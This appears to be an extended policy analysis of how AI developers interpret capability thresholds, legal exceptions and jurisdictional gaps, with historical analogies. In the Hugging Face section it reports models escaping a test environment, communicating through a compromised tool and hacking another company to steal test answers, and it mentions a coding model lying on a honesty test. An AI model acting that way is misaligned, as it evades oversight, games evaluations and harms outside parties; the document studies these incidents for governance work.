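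The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these protections, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a long cyberattack without human direction. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

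The phrase appears in the framework's risk column, where it helps explain how a model might escape OpenAI's monitoring, but the safeguards column contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on LessWrong before the dispute, gave much the same reading as the critics but qualified it with "probably".

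OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework. A separate table lists a misalignment report as a possible response when a model with long-range autonomy is also rated High in any category. That entry would add little for cybersecurity if every model rated High in that category already needed the protections.

But OpenAI also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. The critics' reading is better because, in that passage, a lack of autonomy is something the company has to demonstrate to meet the requirement, not a reason the requirement never applies.

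The difference mattered because OpenAI, by its own account, had no robust tests or threshold for autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which sets tasks in a computer's command line. A spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed the result. The evidence in the system card was mixed. US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI's own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage attacks.

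OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards under its own reading of the framework.

The company monitored its staff's use of the model and thought the results suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. But it reviewed the activity only afterwards, and admitted that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal risks. Nolan reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

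### The "Critical" threshold and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. In a technical report, OpenAI traced the escape to a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool for storing software. Agents had already used Artifactory to message each other in May and had compromised it in early July.

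OpenAI conceded that it could have responded faster to some of these early signals, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, and the European Commission has taken up the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. A model can qualify either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack.

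| Route | Words of the definition | What is known of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws | "functional zero-day exploits" | Met. The agents exploited at least one flaw that nobody had known about. |
| Unknown flaws | "of all severity levels" | Not shown. It is unclear how severe the flaws were. |
| Unknown flaws | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Doubtful. The known targets were OpenAI's own environment and Hugging Face. |
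| Unknown flaws | "without human intervention" | Apparently met. The agents reportedly worked alone for days. |
| New attack | "devise and execute end-to-end" | Apparently met. They went from a closed test environment to another company's systems. |
| New attack | "novel strategies" | Probably met, because the attack used a previously unknown flaw. |
| New attack | "against hardened targets" | Disputable. The definition sets no standard for "hardened". |
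| New attack | "given only a high level desired goal" | Apparently met. The agents had a test to pass, and nobody is known to have told them to attack Hugging Face. |

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that the models had reached the threshold on a plain reading, but acknowledged the difficulty with "all severity levels". The phrase might require a model to exploit flaws that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. No single breach could show that a model can exploit flaws of every severity in many systems, so a developer can nearly always deny that its model has met that part of the definition.

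The new-attack route fits the breach much better, and either route is enough. In February, OpenAI had used the framework's risk column to narrow a requirement. For Critical capability, the same column lists new zero-days as an example of a novel operation, so by OpenAI's own method the strategy was novel. OpenAI could still argue that the target wasn't "hardened", since a developer can treat any successful attack as evidence that the target was weak.

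OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached Critical. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and called it the first model to be designated Critical, so the models that broke into Hugging Face had not received that designation.

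The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the actual pause was partial. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some Astra training continued under stricter security, while much other work on the model waited for the new controls.

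This may still have complied with the framework, because the halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, and OpenAI writes the specification. The response still took significant resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute it covered.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, eleven days after the first Astra announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI had good reasons for a rewrite, since much of the document dated from 2023 and the company now wanted stronger safeguards during training as well as before release.

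The promise to halt may not be enforceable under SB 53 in any case. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the framework that California law requires. This document repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word in its top cyber tier, but it contains no express duty to halt development. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

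### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Anthropic has changed its safeguards as well as the consequences of reaching a threshold. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it removed protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was about to apply to that model. A company might make that change because it had found the old standard unrealistic or because it could not meet it in time.

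Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, Anthropic published the framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety requirements.

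Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors moved ahead. These accounts give anyone drafting a capability threshold reason to be wary of a developer's own assessment, which is weaker evidence the more the developer would lose by finding that the threshold had been reached.

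On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold applies if the acceleration is observed or expected. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

Five days earlier METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, had published an assessment of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with research probably explained most of the increase. It also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.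 Outsiders therefore can't check whether observation alone would have met the threshold earlier.

A threshold that applies once a dangerous capability is expected is still a good idea, because it can take effect before the capability exists. Anthropic's declaration also fits Karnofsky's account, since the company made it after giving up the promise to pause, but one case isn't enough to show that the weaker consequence made the admission easier.

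### Telling relabelling from correction

Some capability definitions should change, because developers wrote them before the capabilities existed, and a phrase such as "all severity levels" can turn out to be nearly impossible to test. If companies could never correct such phrases, they would have to follow rules that no longer matched the danger.

The timing of a change is some evidence of its motive. OpenAI announced its reading of "in conjunction with" alongside the model that relied on it, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before a release. But large developers release models so often that almost any change will come shortly before a release. Timing therefore reveals less than whether a particular model would have failed under the old wording.

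Public notice lets outsiders ask that question, and it is more useful if it comes before the release. OpenAI put its interpretation in a note deep in a system card instead of amending the framework first. Anthropic was more open. It dropped its promise to pause instead of relabelling it, and its staff explained why, though the change left the public with less protection.

It is harder for a company to fake whether a change adds to or reduces its obligations. OpenAI added to its own when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and Astra as possibly Critical without definite proof of either, but its reading of the misalignment rule reduced them. A company can loosen a rule honestly, but it should be able to name the harmless case that the old wording caught and show that the new wording still covers the original danger.

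None of this evidence settles the dispute while the developer also rules on it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. Governments also reinterpret their own commitments, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the 1980s.

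Companies can dispute even a more precise criterion if they decide which models it covers. Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher compares this with financial accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. Ball's argument supports letting companies draft the definitions, but not letting them settle disputes over them.

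In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring and stronger security during development, though it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost of such requirements could shield large developers from smaller rivals. As reported, the request would add duties without giving an outsider the power to decide whether a model had reached a threshold.

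A legislature could let companies write the definitions but hold each model to those in force when its training began, unless later ones are stricter. It could also presume that a model has a capability if the developer has no adequate test for it. This presumption would burden the developers of some harmless models, so developers would need a quick way to rebut it before an independent reviewer. Under these rules, before its staff used GPT-5.3-Codex on a large scale, OpenAI would have had to protect against misalignment in the model or persuade the reviewer that it lacked long-range autonomy.

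## Exceptions for military, research and internal use

A developer that cannot deny its model has a forbidden capability can look for an exception. Most prohibitions need some exceptions, because governments rarely accept limits on their armed forces that their rivals have not accepted, and a researcher testing whether safety training removes a hidden flaw has to build a model with one.

An exception can depend on who does the work, why they do it, or how far along it is. Suppose Northgate's country bans AI models that can design a dangerous virus.

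| What the exception depends on | Example | How Northgate could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The ban does not bind the armed forces. | It builds the model under a defence contract and keeps the know-how. |
| Purpose | The ban does not cover scientific research. | It opens an institute, gives the project a research question and sells what comes out. |
| Stage | The ban applies once a model is on the market. | It never releases the model, but its staff use it every day. |

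If an exception depends on who is doing the work, an inspector can usually check it, but exempting the army does not limit what the army may do. If it depends on purpose, a developer can easily claim the right purpose, and that purpose can change once the model exists. An exception that ends on release is simple to apply because the release date is public, but it is safe only if the model can do no harm before then. A company can also rely on it indefinitely by never releasing the model, as Northgate did with its teacher model.

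### Military and national security work

The EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, whatever type of body uses it, so a private contractor can benefit from it and an army that lends its system to the police can lose it. Under the Act's *Recital 24*, a system sold for both defence and law enforcement has to comply with the Act, and so does a military system put to civilian use. But when an army adopts a civilian product, the Act does not cover the military use.

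The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act excluded only military systems. Under Slovenia's presidency, the member governments added exclusions for national security and research, according to a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022). The Act exempts national security but not public security, and the two are hard to separate, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out.

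A government could use the AI Act's national security exclusion to get around the ban on live facial recognition by police. Its interior ministry could hand the cameras at a demonstration to the domestic intelligence service and describe the demonstration as a threat to the state. The EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned telecommunications data, and the AI Act has its own express exclusion, so it is unclear how closely a court would examine the ministry's claim.

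There are two reasonable arguments for the exclusion. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and Recital 24 argues that international law is the better framework for lethal force. The second argument is weaker because no treaty deals specifically with military AI.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights body that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence. It also lets a state decline to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", as long as the state respects international law and its own democratic institutions. "Related to" is much looser than "exclusively", the word used in the EU's AI Act. A vendor that sells one surveillance system to both the intelligence service and the ordinary police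 must comply with the AI Act, but a government could plausibly keep the same system outside the convention.

### The OpenAI–Pentagon contract

A customer can also negotiate its exceptions privately. In February 2026 Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use its models on some classified material, but not to let the Pentagon use them on bulk commercial data about Americans, such as location and browsing records. Its talks with the Pentagon collapsed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Within hours, OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon. It announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains only extracts from the contract.

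The extracts begin by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", so each red line has to narrow that permission.

The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the clause has no effect. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Similarly, the clause on other high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a human's approval under the same authorities.

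The original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Critics found three ways round it. Almost any internal rule is a constraint, so monitoring under a rule may not be "unconstrained". Information that a broker sells may not be "private". The phrase "consistent with these authorities" ties the ban to the laws that agencies already cite when they buy such data. Transformer notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk phone-location data and did not think it needed a warrant. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that the government could in effect carry out mass surveillance by having AI analyse purchased data, and that US law does not prohibit this.

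The contract also prohibits using the system for domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit. That Act generally bars troops from police work, but makes an exception where Congress has authorised their use, as in the Insurrection Act.

After a public backlash, the two sides agreed on 2 March to further language that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also states that it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data. Neither side had formally signed the language when Axios' *Scoop* reported it.

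The addition dealt with the widest gap in the first version, since the Pentagon can no longer argue that purchased location records are not "private information". The dispute then moved to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". American agencies that gather foreigners' communications in bulk also pick up Americans' messages, which they call incidental collection. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept, in *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, that the wording would let the department say such collection was unintentional. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

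"Intentionally" has a legitimate use, because without it a single American's name in a foreign intelligence file could put the Pentagon in breach. A drafter could keep the word in the rule on collecting data and separately forbid any search aimed at an American, wherever the data came from.

OpenAI replies that the wording is only one of its protections. It runs the models in the cloud, not on weapons or other devices, which in its view rules out fully autonomous weapons. It controls the safeguards around the models, and its own security-cleared engineers work with the government. It also says the contract applies surveillance and weapons law as it stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

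The published text gives little support to that last claim. Only Directive 3000.09 is cited with a date that identifies a particular version, and that citation is in a sentence about testing. The human-control clause refers to whatever law or policy "requires", without giving a date. Jain likewise saw nothing in the extracts that would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies.

Cloud-only deployment is a better protection because it does not depend on how anyone interprets a word. It keeps the model off a drone that has to fly without a data link, but the model could still be part of a system that picks targets on a server and sends them to a drone. OpenAI's control over the safeguards is harder to assess. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in Transformer, asks which provision prevails if the safeguards block a lawful use, and the extracts do not contain an answer. According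 to The Intercept, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the contract.

OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. Read literally, this requirement also covers the Defense Intelligence Agency and would be the broadest restriction, but it is not in the contract language that OpenAI published.

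### Tests that reach the outside world

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. One covers models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The other covers any research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. According to Recital 25, the exclusions are meant to protect scientific freedom and innovation.

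A developer might stretch the second exclusion by calling a live trial a laboratory test. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, describes hypothetical ways to do this, including adding live data to a simulated environment and splitting a model across several systems.

In late 2026, the argument was about tests that unintentionally affected outside systems. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing and that its drafters had never foreseen such escapes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an anonymous Commission official, who replied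 that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

A month earlier, the Commission had taken a broader position, telling Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. It is hard to see how the duty can apply throughout training if nobody will enforce it during testing. The Commission's public Q&A page, *Scope and objectives*, also puts research before release outside the Act.

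The exception for real-world testing does not clearly help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies. An agent's escape from a closed environment is not a trial of that kind.

The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on the EU market at the time of the test, because the exclusion for work before release would have ended. This may apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had newly released. The other, more capable model is the harder case because it was unreleased. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption.

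Scannell's reading is closer to the text for an unreleased model, and a company facing a fine of up to 3% of annual sales is entitled to know in advance what the law covers. But the official's reading better fits the purpose of the exclusion. A legislature can exempt tests because they normally harm nobody outside the laboratory, and that reason no longer applies when an agent gets out.

The Council of Europe's convention exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless they are tested in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Testing an agent that can break into systems holding people's private data could meet that condition even before the agent escaped. But the convention gives states considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, so the same wording would constrain those companies more in a national statute.

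By early December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January.

### Use inside the company

A model can be finished, powerful and in daily use without being on sale. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the Act probably covers most models of this kind. The argument has three steps:

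- Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so letting staff there use it is enough.
- The Act covers a general-purpose model only once it is on the market, but Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
- Staff rarely use a bare model. They use a system that connects the model to tools, files and permissions.

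The same recital also supports the opposing argument, because it exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption in a footnote, but a company's lawyers would make it their main argument. They would have some trouble arguing that it covers a model that writes the training code for the company's next product. Pistillo accepts that whether internal use is exempt remains an open question. California's SB 53 avoids that question by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

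A company could instead describe its internal work as scientific research. Pistillo reads that exclusion narrowly, because its "sole purpose" wording does not cover a model with any second use and Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo distinguishes the two kinds of research by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would count as scientific research, but a system that makes better use of the company's chips would not.

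Pistillo recognises that neither size nor purpose is a reliable guide on its own. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific, and a general discovery about learning can end up in a product. For a prohibition, a size limit is the better starting point because an inspector can measure it. Large scientific projects could apply for permission by name. Narrow rules burden academics, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that in many cases the Act already fails to account for how they work.

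### Japan's scientific whaling

In 2014 the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Japan's Antarctic whaling was really for scientific research. The International Whaling Commission had voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, but Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set the number of whales and the conditions itself. Japan began issuing such permits for the Antarctic in 1987, and the meat went on sale.

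Australia sued Japan in 2010 over JARPA II, the second Antarctic programme. Japan argued that Article VIII left the decision largely to the government that issued the permit. In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the Court accepted that a government has some discretion, but held that its perception alone could not determine whether the killing was for scientific research. The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

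Under this test, Australia did not have to prove a motive. The judges compared the research plan with what Japan had done. Australia had quoted the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency, who told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat, but the Court did not rely on the remark. It held that selling the meat did not by itself make the programme unlawful, since the convention expects governments to have the whales processed.

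| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whales | About 850 a year | 853 in 2005–06, falling to 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whales | 50 a year | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whales | 50 a year | None |
| Peer-reviewed papers | Results on the programme's stated aims | Two, neither on those aims |

The two papers used data from nine whales, while the programme had killed about 3,600. One of the programme's aims was to model competition between species, which was hardly possible with so few fin whales and no humpbacks. Protesters caused part of the shortfall in minkes. But Japan did not change its aims or targets and said the smaller catch was still useful, which suggested that it had never needed 850 minkes. It had also doubled the minke target from the previous programme without waiting for that programme's final scientific review, and had made little effort to find out whether non-lethal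 methods would be enough.

The Court accepted that JARPA II involved activities that could broadly be called scientific research. But it ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not "for purposes of" research, and ordered Japan to revoke them.

Japan cancelled the next season's Antarctic catch. In October 2015 it stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea. That winter it started a new programme with a target of 333 minkes a year, although an expert panel had concluded that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. In 2019 Japan left the convention, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The judgment cut the Antarctic catch but did not keep Japan within the rules, and a party to an AI treaty could leave in the same way.

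An AI inspector could use the Court's method. If Northgate's institute claims to study how to detect virus-design models, the inspector can ask why the institute needs the largest model it can train on its chips, what it has published, and whether a smaller model would be enough for the research.

### Submarine fuel and a "peaceful" explosion

States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept international inspection of their nuclear material. Paragraph 14 of the standard inspection agreement lets them withdraw material from inspection for military uses that the treaty does not forbid, chiefly submarine reactors. Some navies use reactor fuel enriched enough for a bomb. The state must declare the quantity and composition of the material, and inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use, but inspectors cannot examine the military activity.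 No state had used the paragraph when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear submarines. Australia has said that it will receive the reactors as sealed, welded units and will not enrich or reprocess fuel. These measures make the fuel harder to divert and do not require anyone to reveal the submarine's design.

In May 1974 India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The claim had some basis, because American and Soviet engineers had also studied nuclear explosions for digging and mining. But Canada had warned India in 1971 that it did not accept nuclear explosions as a peaceful use, and it suspended nuclear cooperation after the test. Raja Ramanna, a leader of the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb. The treaty avoids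 disputes over purpose by forbidding its non-nuclear members to make "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. When the peaceful and the forbidden object are the same, a drafter should ban the object whatever its stated purpose.

### Ways to narrow an exception

**A closed list of purposes** is the simplest way to limit an exception. The AI Act lets police use live facial recognition only for the searches, threats and crimes it lists, so they cannot add other purposes. A list works less well for research because nobody can predict every useful question. A single broad entry, such as "national security", can also make the list ineffective.

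**A declaration** commits the user to a purpose and a scale before the work begins. The Court could test JARPA II only because Japan had put its aims and sample sizes in writing. Under the submarine rule, a state can declare amounts and keep designs secret. A defence ministry could similarly report how many chips and how much training compute an exempt project uses without describing the model. But a declaration alone doesn't stop anyone from going ahead. The whaling convention's Scientific Committee received Japan's plans before each programme but could only comment on them.

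**Outside review** adds an independent decision on whether a project qualifies for the exception. In the whaling case, that decision came more than eight years after the programme began. Such a delay would be far too long for an AI model, which somebody can copy in an afternoon, so the reviewer has to rule before training starts. Secret military work also needs a reviewer who has security clearance and does not answer to the ministry that wants the model. Judges who already approve surveillance warrants could do this, though they would need technical staff.

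An **expiry date** makes the user justify the exception again. JARPA II had no end date, and the Court counted that against it. Under a one-year research permit, Northgate's institute would have to stop after a year unless it could show results that match its declared aim. The model would still exist after the permit expired, so the permit should also require the institute to delete the parameters or place them in supervised storage at that point.

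## Moving prohibited work abroad

A developer that finds no suitable exception can do the work in a country without the ban. If the ban covers only work done in the home country, the move is legal, and the finished model is easy to bring back. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte, which a fast connection can transfer in a few hours.

Suppose Northgate wants to carry out a training run that its country bans. The company could move the work abroad in four ways, and a different basis for jurisdiction applies to each.

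| Move | What Northgate does | Hook | What the hook misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocating the developer | It moves its staff and head office. | Nationality of the people doing the work | Foreign staff, and the company itself once it has a new nationality |
| Renting computers abroad | Its staff stay at home and send the run to a foreign data centre. | Territory, if the ban covers ordering a run; otherwise control of the hardware, through conditions on chip sales | Chips from other suppliers |
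| Using a subsidiary or partner | A foreign company trains the model and shares it. | Ownership | A partner in which Northgate has no stake |
| Serving users from outside | It runs the model abroad for customers at home. | The place where people use the output | A dangerous model with no customers at home |

The second row shows that a law's coverage can depend on one verb. A law against "training" a model in the country may not cover an engineer there who starts a training run in another country, but a law that also prohibits causing anyone to train a model would.

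Prohibitions based on nationality are harder to avoid by moving work abroad, because people can't change citizenship as easily as companies can relocate. In October 2022, for example, the United States forbade its citizens and residents to support advanced chip production in China without a licence, wherever they worked.

### German rearmament abroad

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and denied it an air force, tanks and submarines. Some of these bans were tied to German territory. Article 171 prohibited making tanks in Germany or importing them, and under Article 191 the construction or acquisition of any submarine "shall be forbidden in Germany".

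Article 179 of the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from sending military missions abroad and required it to stop its nationals from joining foreign forces or giving military instruction in other countries. But the article did not cover Germans who went abroad to be taught by other Germans, or engineers who designed weapons for foreign customers. The Allied inspectors could work only in Germany, and neither the Soviet Union nor the Netherlands was a party to the treaty.

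The German and Soviet armies began to cooperate secretly in the early 1920s. From 1925 the German army ran a flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, with fifty fighters bought from the Dutch manufacturer Fokker. The school trained about 120 fighter pilots, who formally left the army before they travelled. From 1929 a tank school near Kazan, called Kama, trained about thirty German officers alongside Soviet ones. German companies built experimental tanks at home, called them tractors and shipped them to Kama for testing.

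Much of this secretly violated the treaty. Building the tanks broke Article 171, whatever their makers called them, and teaching Soviet officers broke Article 179. The flying school was easier to defend on the treaty's wording, but a hidden corps of army pilots was hard to reconcile with the ban on an air force.

The submarine work was much closer to pure circumvention. In 1922 German shipyards, with the navy's support, set up a Dutch company, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, which designed submarines for foreign navies. Germans helped to test the submarines at sea, but yards in Rotterdam, Turku and Cádiz built them, so nobody constructed or acquired a submarine in Germany.

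In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported Germany's military cooperation with Moscow, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in the German parliament. The Allied inspectors still left Germany the next month as planned, and the schools stayed open until Hitler ended the arrangement in 1933.

The work abroad contributed most to the submarine fleet. A boat built in Finland became the model for the German navy's small Type II, and one built in Spain became the model for the larger Type I. Britain agreed in June 1935 that Germany could have submarines again, and the navy commissioned its first new one eleven days later.

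The schools mattered less. They produced instructors and tested equipment, but 120 pilots and thirty tank officers could not staff the forces that Germany built after 1933. Civilian flying schools inside Germany also trained pilots, and the first tank that Germany mass-produced owed much to a British design. Most rearmament took place in German factories, openly from 1935, and the other powers did not stop it. The work abroad had preserved knowledge and shortened the early stage of rearmament.

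An AI developer would gain more than Germany did from moving prohibited work abroad, because the developer could bring back a finished model. Germany could bring back drawings and trained people, but it still had to build the submarines.

### Chinese developers and rented chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chips in another country. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network. BIS confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

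*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes guidance under which a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips unless the seller had a licence, but it could rent them from a nearby data centre.

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. It thinks Chinese companies probably also rented chips in the United States, but preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated in October that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end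 of 2027 (ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

Renting chips abroad circumvented the controls if they were meant to keep Chinese developers from using the chips, but not if they were meant only to keep the chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) takes the broader view, describing a new rule as a way to stop companies circumventing the restrictions through data centres in third countries. But BIS itself had published the advice that made renting lawful, so a company that relied on it has a fair defence.

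US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting the chips themselves to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. If the suspicions are right, this was smuggling, which was already illegal.

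### The remote access rule

BIS's new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, regulates remote access to computing power by controlling the chips that provide it. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also covers a later change of use, even by somebody who had no part in the original sale.

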